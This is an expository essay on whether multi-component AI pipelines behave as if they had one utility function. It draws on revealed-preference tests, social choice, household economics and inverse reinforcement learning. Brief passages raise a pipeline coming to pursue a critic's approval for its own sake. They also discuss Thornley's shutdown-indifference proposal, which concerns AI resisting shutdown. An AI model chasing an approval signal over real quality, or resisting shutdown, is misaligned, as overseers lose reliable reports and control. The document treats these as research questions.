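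Averaging the runs hides the problem. The average bundles are (2, 1.5) in the first week and (1.5, 2) in the second. These satisfy GARP because the second bundle would have cost 5.5 credits in the first week. But a utility function that fits the averages need not describe any single run.

A better test is whether the frequencies could come from a mixture of consistent buyers. Let a be the share of first-week runs that buy a bundle costing less than 5 credits at the second week's prices, and b the share of second-week runs that buy a bundle costing less than 5 credits at the first week's prices. A single increasing utility function can produce at most one of these two kinds of purchase. So if each run follows an increasing utility function drawn at random from the same distribution in both weeks, a + b can't be more than 1. No mixture fits if both shares are 90%, but one can fit if both are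 40%, even though 16% of randomly paired runs from the two weeks would contradict each other. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) extends this reasoning to any finite number of budgets, using the fact that a finite set of budgets can reveal only finitely many different preference relations.

Passing the mixture test is a weaker result than passing GARP, because the pipeline could still have a different utility function on every run. An observer predicting tomorrow's patch would have to guess which one applies. The alternative is to assume a single utility function with occasional errors and estimate how large the errors are. Seror took a statistical approach of this kind in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), partly because a strict pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a failing model came to passing.

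### What counts as an outcome

The two-week test could show that the pipeline's choices were inconsistent only because it treated (1, 2) as the same outcome in both weeks. Suppose the observer instead describes the first purchase as "one feature and two sets of tests, bought when tests cost 2". Then no outcome is available twice, so the choices can't contradict each other. A utility function that assigns 1 to each purchase the pipeline made and 0 to everything else fits all of them.

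Shah's 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses a general version of this trick to support his objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything a system has observed and done so far, and let a be a possible next action. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the system maximizes U. The construction works even for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

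In Seror's experiments, several language models behaved much like this agent, choosing "Option 1" in every constrained choice. Such a model maximizes a utility function over positions in a list. The same answers can look inconsistent if the observer describes the options by their content, as in Seror's test.

Shah's argument doesn't show that AI systems lack goals. He grants that nobody would build a capable system that picks its actions by their first letter, but the mathematics doesn't imply this. AI Impacts describes goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. To test for that, an observer needs a list of outcomes that does more than restate the behavior.

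For the maintenance pipeline, a reasonable list would cover results that the operator could check after the run, such as whether the import works, how many records it lost, which tests pass, how long the run took and what it cost. It would leave out the order of the options, the wording of the request and the exact messages between components. The way developers train models gives some support for this choice, because if a developer scored a model on whether its code passed tests, the model's choices probably depend more on test results than on the order of the options.

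The critic's approval is harder to classify. The operator values it only as a sign that the patch is good, but a pipeline could come to choose patches for the approval itself. The observer can try one list with approval and one without, and see which better predicts the system's choices in held-out situations.

A list that is too short can instead make a consistent pipeline appear to contradict itself. Suppose the pipeline prefers a quick patch to a well-tested one in an internal report, but prefers the well-tested patch in the billing code. These choices conflict if the list includes only speed and testing, but not if it also includes the damage a fault would do. Failing the consistency test therefore shows only that no increasing utility function fits the choices when outcomes are described by that list. The observer could always remove the conflict by adding another detail, but each addition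 makes the same outcome less likely to recur, so the utility function predicts less. To prevent this, the observer should fix the list before looking at the choices.

### GARP tests of language models

Chen and colleagues ran an early GARP test on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT in 2023. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and asked it to divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They collected 100 sets of 25 decisions for each of these four domains, a total of 10,000 decisions. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States.

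The test had high power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The model still passed most of the time, but its scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues presented the choice differently.

| Domain | Sets out of 100 with no violation | Average index | Average index for people | Average index with prices reworded | Average index with 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
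| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded version gave the number of points per unit of a good instead of units per point. The budgets were identical, so a buyer with a stable utility function over the goods would have made the same choices. People's scores also fell in some domains, but the model's fell further. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on common phrases from its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar. Increasing the randomness of its outputs made little difference to the index, but at the highest setting 9.8% of its responses were invalid, and the analysis left these out. In a pipeline, an unusable reply from one component can decide whether a patch gets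 installed, so an observer would have to count it.

Later studies also found that consistency depends on the setup. Chen and colleagues had found that changing the decision maker's age, sex, education or ethnicity in the prompt did not affect the index. But Wen (2025), whose results Andrews summarizes, found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made models substantially less likely to satisfy GARP. This matters for pipelines because they usually create their components by giving a model different roles. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who tested models against the axioms of expected utility, which extend utility functions to choices with uncertain results. They found widespread violations, but fewer when the models reasoned more before answering.

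### Utility Engineering and its critics

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 510 possible outcomes in 30 categories. They reported that a utility function could represent the answers, that the preferences were stable and transitive, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent. They took this as a sign that models develop value systems that their developers didn't program.

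*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. The researchers tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. From the original outcomes they built 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of one outcome, with each version containing more of what makes the outcome worth choosing than the one before. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, repeating each pair 20 times and reversing the order half the time. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer any better version to that statement.

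Across 16 model configurations, the share of times a model chose the ladder's outcome never fell from one version to the next in 59.5% of cases on average, with results ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models nearly always recognized the better of two versions of the same outcome when shown both, with an average accuracy of 97.3% where Ajayi and colleagues measured it. Yet a model could prefer the better version in that comparison and still choose it less often than the worse one against an outside statement. Coherence also did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, Mini 54.1% and the full-sized GPT-5.4 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

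These figures probably make the models look more incoherent than they are, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, 10.1%, because of small dips, although a steadily rising curve fitted its choices about as well as those of the highest scorer, Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The test can also be too lenient. A model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, because its choices never change, and the average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat.

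Ajayi and colleagues also tested prediction on held-out choices. For each ladder, they fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons, using the version's position on the ladder and the statement it was compared with, then predicted the remaining 20%. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the fitted model ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the positions. So an approximate utility function can predict choices well even when exact consistency fails. However, this was a fairly easy test because the held-out comparisons used the same ladders and statements as the rest.

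In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues use this to estimate utilities for language models that fall short of maximizing expected utility. They then separate the losses caused by false beliefs from those caused by misaligned preferences. Their method describes a model's behavior but does not identify what produces it.

A model also may not act on the statements it chooses. For example, a model that says it would rather have more tests may not write any when doing so means giving something up. *Utility Engineering* and the ladder experiment rely on answers to questions, whereas an observer of a pipeline wants to explain the patches it installs.

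### Testing a whole pipeline

Andrews's August 2026 review of this research lists no study that has run a GARP test on a whole pipeline. The closest case it mentions is a forecasting system in which a supervisor component reconciles several forecasts of the same event, but that case concerns probabilities rather than choices between goods. Evidence on single models can't substitute for such a test, because a pipeline's purchases also depend on its role prompts, its stopping rule and what the program passes along.

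Andrews advises testing a model within one fixed role, since its answers may differ between roles. In a pipeline the roles differ by design, so the observer would have to keep all the prompts fixed and test only the bundles that the whole system finally buys. Which components receive the prices also matters. If the program sends them to the planner but not to the critic, the critic may reject a bundle even though the alternative costs twice as much.

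To test the maintenance pipeline, an observer could draw 25 sets of prices at random, as Chen and colleagues did, and run each set 20 times, clearing the memory between runs. The 500 runs would be feasible for small tasks. The observer could then fit a utility function to 20 of the price sets and check whether it predicts what the pipeline buys in the other five. However, real maintenance work rarely comes with prices. Its logs mostly record sequences of actions, and the observer would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from those.

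## How can components with clear goals form a system without one?

A pipeline can fail a consistency test even if each of its components would pass. Every component may consistently follow a stable ranking of the patches, while the program that combines their verdicts produces choices that fit no utility function.

### Majority voting

Suppose the operator replaces the critic with three reviewers. The program shows them two patches at a time and lets the majority decide. The reviewers rank a short patch, a well-tested patch and a fast patch like this:

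| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | well-tested | fast |
| 2 | well-tested | fast | short |
| 3 | fast | short | well-tested |

Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer the short patch to the well-tested one. Reviewers 1 and 2 prefer the well-tested patch to the fast one, and reviewers 2 and 3 prefer the fast patch to the short one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no single reviewer's do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

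The pipeline still has to install a patch, so the program might hold a vote between two patches and then a second vote between the winner and the third. If it starts with the short and well-tested patches, the short one wins and then loses to the fast one. If it starts with the well-tested and fast patches, the well-tested one wins and then loses to the short one. The program installs whichever patch it holds back for the second vote. To predict the result, an observer has to know the order of the votes as well as the reviewers' goals.

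Such cycles needn't be common. Three reviewers with six possible rankings each have 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur at all if the options lie along a line and every voter prefers options closer to their own favorite. In that case, an odd number of voters always choose the median voter's favorite. This helps explain why treating countries as single agents worked fairly well in the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues when the median vote decided. Patches differ in speed, length, safety and other ways, so a pipeline's options may not fit along a single line.

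### Judgments that contradict each other

Voting can also make a system's beliefs inconsistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the three reviewers vote on whether the crash comes from the leap-year rule, whether that rule is safe to change tonight, and whether to install the patch. They all agree that the program should install the patch if and only if the first two answers are both yes.

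| | Leap-year rule to blame? | Safe to change? | Install? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each reviewer's are consistent. An observer who took the intentional stance would predict that the pipeline installs the patch. That prediction is wrong if the program follows the vote in the last column.

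The operator could avoid the contradiction by having the reviewers vote only on the first two questions and letting the program draw the conclusion, or by having them vote only on the last question. With the same reviewers, the patch goes in under the first procedure but not under the second. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure gives every member an equal say and settles each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, it can't guarantee complete and consistent judgments for every combination of consistent members. Guaranteeing consistency requires something else, such as a rule in the program about which questions come first.

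### A critic's veto

Few of the pipelines described so far decide by majority vote. More often, a critic can block a patch. The planner has a veto too, since it needn't propose a patch it considers worse than the current code. So suppose the program replaces the current code only if neither component would be worse off, and that the two components assign these utilities:

| Option | Planner | Critic |
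|---|---|---|
| Current code | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A | 2 | 1 |
| Patch B | 1 | 2 |
| Patch A+ | 2.1 | 1.1 |

If the first offer is A, both components gain and the program installs it. The planner then blocks a later offer of B because its utility would fall from 2 to 1. If the first offer is B, the program installs B, and the critic then blocks A because its own utility would fall. Two identical pipelines with the same patches available can therefore end up running different code, and neither will switch.

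The pipeline has no preference between A and B, but it doesn't value them equally either. Economists call such preferences incomplete. If the pipeline valued A and B equally, it should give up B for any small improvement on A. Patch A+ is such an improvement, since both components prefer it to A. Yet a pipeline that holds B also refuses A+, because the critic's utility would fall from 2 to 1.1.

No utility function can represent the pipeline's preferences if having no preference between two options means they have equal utility. A and B would need the same number, and so would A+ and B. Then A and A+ would also have the same number, although the pipeline always accepts A+ in place of A. An observer could instead require only that utility rise with every switch the pipeline accepts. Giving the current code, A, A+ and B the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 meets this condition, but so does giving them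 0, 2, 3 and 1. The first function ranks B above A, and the second ranks A above B. The pipeline's choices can't show which ranking is right because it has no preference between A and B.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described this pattern in *Why Subagents?* (2019), using the example of a committee that must agree unanimously on pizza toppings. He contrasted it with cyclic preferences, like those that keep Omohundro's traveler driving in circles. A system with mutual vetoes never accepts a switch that makes any member worse off, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of switches that ends in a loss. Omohundro's argument therefore doesn't show that this system needs a utility function. Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Its traders may each have a utility function, but what the market does at given prices depends on how past trades have distributed wealth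 among them.

He also argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. The size of the smallest committee that can represent them is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two for the four options above. The order dimension describes the system's behavior and needn't match its number of components. A pipeline of five components might behave like a committee of two, and so might a single model.

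The veto rule also leaves some choices open. If the pipeline is running the old code, both components would accept a switch to either A or B. In practice the planner proposes first, so the pipeline will probably end up with A. After many such runs, an observer might infer that the pipeline maximizes the planner's utility among the patches the critic will accept. That inference would predict new runs from the old code well, but it would fail for runs that start with B in place.

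### Can the components bargain their way to one objective?

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits the researcher Nate Soares with persuading him that members with vetoes can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of those vetoes.

Suppose that on half of all nights the pipeline holds patch A and is offered B, and on the other half it holds B and is offered A+. With both vetoes in force, it refuses every offer, and each component's average utility is 1.5. Now suppose the planner agrees to let B replace A, and in return the critic agrees to let A+ replace B. The pipeline then ends up with B on half of the nights and A+ on the other half, and each component averages 1.55. Both gain because B is as common as before and A has been replaced by A+, which both prefer to A.

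The exchange of vetoes sometimes needs adjusting. If the pipeline held A on 60% of nights and B on 40%, giving up both vetoes completely would make B more common and leave the planner worse off. If the planner instead let B through only two-thirds of the time, B would stay at 40% and both components would still gain.

After a full exchange, the pipeline ranks A+ above B and B above A, so it behaves as if it had a utility function. Wentworth claims more generally that such a bargain is available whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. If there are no such options, a utility function already fits the system's preferences. He concludes that components free to make binding agreements will tend to become a single utility maximizer.

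He presents this as an informal argument and lists several gaps. The components have to think ahead when they make the agreement, although the model has them ignore the future when considering each offer. They also need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, and their bargaining must not break down. The components of the maintenance pipeline would struggle to meet these conditions, since they remember nothing between rounds and can't hold each other to promises. But Wentworth points out that a designer or a training process could complete the preferences in advance. Developers who train a group of components together on a shared score may do this unintentionally.

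Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that a system able to plan ahead could choose to accept B on some nights and A+ on others because this plan beats refusing both. It wouldn't need a permanent preference for B over A, and it could still decline the same switch when the later offers were different. The system would avoid waste while its preferences stayed incomplete. This seems possible, but whether training produces such flexible plans or a fixed ranking is an empirical question that the argument about contracts doesn't settle.

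The dispute affects a proposal by Elliott Thornley to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, just as the pipeline has no preference between A and B. A small benefit attached to either outcome wouldn't make the system prefer it, so the system would have little reason to spend resources resisting or causing its own shutdown. If systems tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard might not last. Wentworth thought the proposal couldn't work until someone found a way around his argument.

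### When components do add up to one objective

The simplest case is a pipeline whose components all have the same utility function and the same information. They will never outvote or veto each other, and their shared function describes the whole system.

Components with different goals can also produce one objective if the program gives each a fixed weight. Let the planner's weight be w and the critic's 1 − w, and let the program install the patch with the highest weighted sum. Patch A then scores 1 + w, B scores 2 − w and A+ scores 1.1 + w. If w is between 0.45 and 0.5, the pipeline ranks A+ above B and B above A, as it did after the bargain. A smaller w ranks B highest, and a larger one ranks A above B. Whatever w is, the ranking is complete and doesn't depend on which patch came first.

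The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. He assumed that each member and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

By the last assumption, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for those gambles, and the group's must be too. A function that always preserves halfway points is linear. If the group also favors any change that helps some members and hurts none, all the weights can be positive.

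The theorem assumes that the group ranks gambles consistently, so it doesn't show that a real group will have an objective. The three reviewers violate this assumption by voting in a cycle, and the planner and critic violate it by not ranking A and B at all. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights.

The components must also agree on probabilities. Suppose the planner is 90% sure that a patch will work all weekend, while the critic gives it a 10% chance. Both might accept a bet that lets the winner decide on the next disputed patch. If they make the bet, one of them will have more influence on Monday, although neither will have changed its goals. Fixed weights on their goals can't describe this pipeline, but weights that change over time might.

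### The household as a model for a pipeline

Economists have worked with moving weights for decades because they often know what a household bought but not who in it made the decisions. The older approach treats the household as one buyer with one utility function. The collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member a separate utility function and assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The household then acts as if it maximized

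μ uₐ + u_b

within its budget, where uₐ and u_b are the members' utilities and μ is the relative weight of member a.

The weight can change with prices and income, and with what economists call distribution factors, which affect who gets their way but not what anyone wants or can afford. A pipeline's stopping rule could be one. The critic has a lot of power if the program leaves the software unchanged after three rejections, but the planner has more if the program installs the last patch anyway.

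The collective model explains the purchases under the two budgets, which no increasing utility function could fit. The pipeline spent a fifth of its credits on features in the first week and four-fifths in the second. Suppose one component's objective depends only on the number of features, f, and the other's only on the number of sets of tests, t. If the pipeline maximizes w log f + (1 − w) log t, it spends a share w of its budget on features. Setting w to 0.2 in the first week and 0.8 in the second reproduces both purchases exactly.

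But with two components, this explanation fits any purchases if there are only two goods or only two weeks of records. If there are two goods, one component could want only features and the other only tests. Every way of spending the whole budget is then efficient, because more of one good means less of the other. If there are two weeks, each component could have been in charge for one of them. The *Supplement to "The Collective Model of Household Consumption"* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) proves that purchases can contradict a model with M members only if there are at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations.

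With two components, a contradiction can look like this. There are three goods, and each week a different one costs 5 credits while the other two cost 1 each. Every week the pipeline buys four units of the expensive good and one of each cheap good, for 22 credits. At any week's prices, the bundle from either of the other weeks costs 10, so the pipeline could have bought both and had 2 credits left. Each component has a favorite among the three weeks' outcomes, so at least one week is neither component's favorite. In that week, the pipeline could have given both components their favorites with money to spare, so its choice was inefficient whatever the weights were.

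To test whether the planner, executor and critic act as an efficient group of three, an observer needs at least four goods and four sets of prices. If the only goods were features and tests, the observer could show that the pipeline lacks a single objective, but could never show that its components fail to cooperate.

### What moving weights do to demand

Economists with enough data can estimate how purchases respond to small price changes. Let q_i be the amount of good i that the household buys, p_j the price of good j, and x total spending. The Slutsky matrix S has the entries

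S_ij = ∂q_i/∂p_j + q_j ∂q_i/∂x.

Each entry of S gives the effect of one price on one purchase when the household is compensated for the loss of purchasing power. For a buyer with a single utility function, S is symmetric, so a small compensated rise in the price of tests changes the number of features bought by as much as the same rise in the price of features changes the number of tests bought.

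In a collective household, a price change can also shift the weight μ. This adds a second matrix:

S = Σ + R, with R_ij = a_i b_j.

Here Σ is the symmetric matrix the household would have if μ stayed fixed, b_j is the effect of price j on μ, and a_i is the effect of μ on the purchase of good i. All the effects in R pass through the single number μ, so each column of R is a multiple of the same list a, which means that R has rank one. Testing this pattern requires at least five goods, because with fewer goods it always holds (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, *The Economics of the Family*, 2010).

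Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also rejected the hypothesis that couples pool their income, which would mean that it makes no difference which partner receives the money. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions for couples. A badly chosen demand formula would probably have made symmetry fail for single people too, so the contrast suggests that the couples lacked a single objective because two people were making the decisions.

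*Opening the Black Box of Intra-Household Decision-Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005) gives weaker support. It tested 148 Russian couples' purchases of 21 kinds of goods, recorded in eight survey rounds between 1994 and 2003. It tested each couple separately, so differences in taste between couples couldn't cause a failure. All 148 passed a necessary test of the collective model, but 117 of them (79%) also passed GARP, so a single utility function fitted their purchases too. The researchers acknowledge that the collective model may be too "generous" for realistic data to violate. The 31 couples who failed GARP show that one utility function isn't always enough, but two people can easily look like one buyer when there are only eight observations.

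The collective model can also be tested on pipelines without price changes, which are rare in maintenance work. The test requires two distribution factors, such as the stopping rule and the position of the critic's comments in the prompt. Suppose a small change to the stopping rule makes the pipeline add four sets of tests and cut two features and two pages of documentation. If moving the critic's comments slightly later in the prompt adds two sets of tests, it should also cut one feature and one page. Both changes affect the output only through the weight, so the ratio between their effects must be the same for every good. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss report that this is the model's only testable prediction when prices don't change. The test also requires at least three goods, because with two goods and a fixed budget the ratios always match.

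Components may also fail to cooperate. If household members contribute separately to goods they all share, the extra matrix R can have a higher rank, up to the number of shared goods. Nearly everything a maintenance pipeline produces is shared, since the planner and critic can't install different patches. A pipeline that fails the rank-one test might therefore still have components with clear goals.

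If the weight never changes, the household has a single objective, U = μ uₐ + u_b, but an observer can't work out from its purchases what each member wants. Adding a small multiple of any function φ of the shared goods to uₐ, and subtracting μ times that amount from u_b, changes the members' goals but leaves U and every purchase the same. An observer who successfully attributes one objective to a pipeline may therefore have learned very little about the goals of its planner and critic. When the weight varies, an observer can usually recover the members' goals, provided each member has some good that only that member uses.

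### Components that share a model

A planner and a critic may be the same network reading much of the same text, unlike members of a household, who have different brains. Two calls to the same model with the same prompt and context have the same policy, so they can disagree only because of random sampling. Different role prompts and messages can make the calls disagree more systematically.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that, without new information from outside, no arrangement of components can do better on average than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the components see. A critic can raise this limit by running a test, but not just by rereading the transcript. Rereading may still catch a real model's mistakes, since the theorem is about an ideal decision-maker. But when a critic uses the same model and reads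 the same files as the planner, its approval is weaker evidence for the plan than an independent reviewer's would be.

Components that share a model can still disagree. Ao and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4.1 mini, first directly and then through chains of calls to the same model.

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One call | 90.7% |
| Chain of two | 41.2% |
| Chain of three | 43.5% |
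| Chain of five | 22.5% |

Guessing among four answers would score 25%. A chain of two was right about 50 percentage points less often than a single call, so the two setups must have given different answers to at least about half the questions. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference came from what the messages left out or distorted. A chain of three that worked with probabilities for the four answers scored 75.2%, so the form of the messages mattered a great deal.

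Components with the same goal may disagree because they have different information, which an observer could easily mistake for a conflict of goals. For example, if the planner has the crash report and the critic has only the test results, they may disagree about a patch even though both have the goal of making the import work. The observer could give both components the full record and have them evaluate the patch again. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from the difference in information; otherwise, it more likely came from the role prompts.

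### Comparing groups with their members

A few recent experiments compare what a group of language models chooses with what its members choose alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a naming game, in which the members interact until they settle on one word as a convention. The researchers measured which word each model favored before any interaction, then counted how often groups agreed on each word.

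The groups often departed from their members' initial preferences. Sometimes they amplified a preference their members already had. Groups whose members were initially neutral still settled on one word more often than the other, and some groups agreed on the word their members had initially disfavored.

These reversals are a problem for applying Harsanyi's theorem, because a weighted sum with positive weights never ranks an option lower when every member prefers it. But the groups may not have acted against their members' wishes, since the members remember earlier exchanges and by the end may each prefer the word the others are using. The experiment does show that measuring components separately, before they have read each other's messages, can lead to the wrong prediction about even the direction of the group's choice.

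Groups of models may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that models agreed more than the people whose discussions they reenacted. If this also happens in pipelines, few vetoes would be weak evidence that the components' goals coincide.

In some systems, a single component, such as an orchestrator, weighs the others' recommendations and picks one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tests something similar by giving a model the preferences of a group's members and having it choose for them. When nobody specified how to combine the preferences, 95.5% of GPT's choices were consistent with a rule labeled ADD, which presumably adds up the members' scores, compared with 59.2% of Qwen's and 43.9% of Claude's. With a different set of preferences, the shares were 55.6% for GPT, 60.9%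 for Qwen and 26.9% for Claude. The models still differed widely when the user explicitly left the decision to them. An operator who replaces the orchestrator's model could therefore change the objective of the whole pipeline without changing what any other component recommends.

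## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from a pipeline's logs?

The maintenance pipeline's ordinary logs record which files a component read, what patch it wrote, which tests passed and whether the critic accepted it. They contain no prices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a record like this.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought a solution could help machines learn skills from experts and could also show what reward a natural system is maximizing. Someone studying a pipeline is in much the same position as someone studying an animal, except that the pipeline's surroundings are easier to control.

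### Which rewards make the behavior optimal

IRL usually models the system's environment as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P_a of moving from one state to another under action a, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows all of these and the system's policy π, but not the reward R.

In the simplest version, R assigns one number to each state. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for π to be optimal:

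(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the system follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward under π. So the condition requires that in every state, the action π takes leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

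Suppose the import is either broken or working. The pipeline always repairs a broken import, though it could wait, and a working import stays working. With γ = 0.9, the working state has value 10 R(working), and the broken state has value R(broken) + 9 R(working). The condition then reduces to R(working) ≥ R(broken). Rewards of 1 for working and 0 for broken satisfy it, as do 100 and −3, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes every policy optimal.

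Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic rules out the zero reward, but nothing in the logs shows that the reward with the widest margin is the right one.

Some policies are consistent only with useless rewards. Suppose the pipeline always replaces whichever patch is installed, the short one or the fast one, with the other, although it could leave either in place. If this behavior is optimal, each patch must be at least as valuable as the other, so their rewards must be equal, which makes any behavior optimal. An observer could get around this by rewarding the act of switching, but that is like adding detail to a list of outcomes until no choices conflict.

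The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of states. Komanduru and Honorio prove that with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) observations are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal, as long as some reward does so by a clear margin. If a state includes all of a company's source code, there are far too many possible states for this, so an observer of a pipeline has to describe each state by a few features.

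### Maximum causal entropy

The optimality condition assumes that the system never makes mistakes. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, instead assumes that the system usually but not always takes the better action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the method step by step.

The observer first chooses features φ(s, a) of each state and action, such as the number of lines changed or whether the import works, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(s, a). The observer then looks for a policy with the same average feature totals as the logs. Any such policy has the same expected reward as the pipeline, whatever the true weights are, because the expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals.

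Many policies match the totals, so the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy. Causal entropy measures how random the choices are, and is calculated by adding up −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) over the steps of a run. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming any regularity that the totals don't require. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends only on what has already happened.

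For given weights θ, the observer finds this policy by working backward from the end of the run:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Here s′ is the next state, and the last step has no V term. Q is the value of an action, including what will probably follow. V is the value of a state, which is slightly higher than the best Q. Actions with a higher Q are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen.

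The observer then compares the policy's feature totals with those in the logs and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α (totals in the logs − totals under the policy),

where α is a small step size. After enough rounds the totals match. When the reward is a weighted sum, this gives the same weights as choosing those that make the logs most probable.

Suppose the pipeline has a draft patch and can either test it further or install it at once, and it tests in 88% of runs. The only feature is 1 for testing and 0 for installing. With θ = 0, the model predicts testing half the time. If α = 1, the first update raises θ to 0.38, and the prediction rises to 59%. θ settles at about 2, because e²/(1 + e²) is about 0.88.

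An older version of the method uses the entropy of whole runs, which also counts randomness in the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that this can make the method predict risk-seeking behavior. Suppose a safe patch has a reward of 1, and a risky one has a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The risky patch's expected reward is −4, so the causal version predicts that the pipeline will choose it less than 1% of the time. The older version predicts 85%, because it weights each run by its probability times the exponential of its reward, and the run with a reward of 5 outweighs the others.

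### Different rewards for the same behavior

Adding a constant to every reward usually changes nothing of interest. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which action is best, but it makes the maximum-entropy model less random, so the predicted rate of testing would rise from 88% to 98%. If the observer also assumed twice as much noise, the prediction would go back to 88%. The observer therefore can't learn how strongly the pipeline prefers testing without knowing how noisy its choices are.

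Potential-based shaping is harder to notice. Let Φ assign any number to each state, and define

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

During a run, the pipeline gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. These amounts cancel, so R′ favors the same policy as R. In the draft-patch example, let γ = 1, Φ(tested) = 10, and Φ = 0 for the draft and installed states:

| Step | R | Change from Φ | R′ |
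|---|---|---|---|
| Install the draft | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Test the draft | −1 | +10 | 9 |
| Install the tested patch | 8 | −10 | −2 |

Under both rewards, installing at once earns 5 in total and testing first earns 7. The gap of 2 again gives an 88% chance of testing. But someone who read R′ as a list of the pipeline's goals would conclude that it places a high value on testing itself and a negative value on installing tested patches.

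Gleave and Toyer prove that R and R′ also lead to the same policy if the transition probabilities change, so the two are equally good for prediction. But an algorithm can easily store a shaped reward in a form that doesn't carry over to the new transitions. If Φ is 7 for the draft, 8 for the tested patch and 0 once the patch is installed, the shaped reward is −2 for installing the draft and 0 for the other two steps. If the algorithm stores these as rewards for actions and the test server then fails, testing leaves the patch a draft. Under R, the pipeline should install at once, because testing again has a reward of −1 and achieves nothing. Under the stored reward, testing still has a reward of 0 and installing has a reward of −2, so the prediction is that the pipeline will keep testing for as long as it can.

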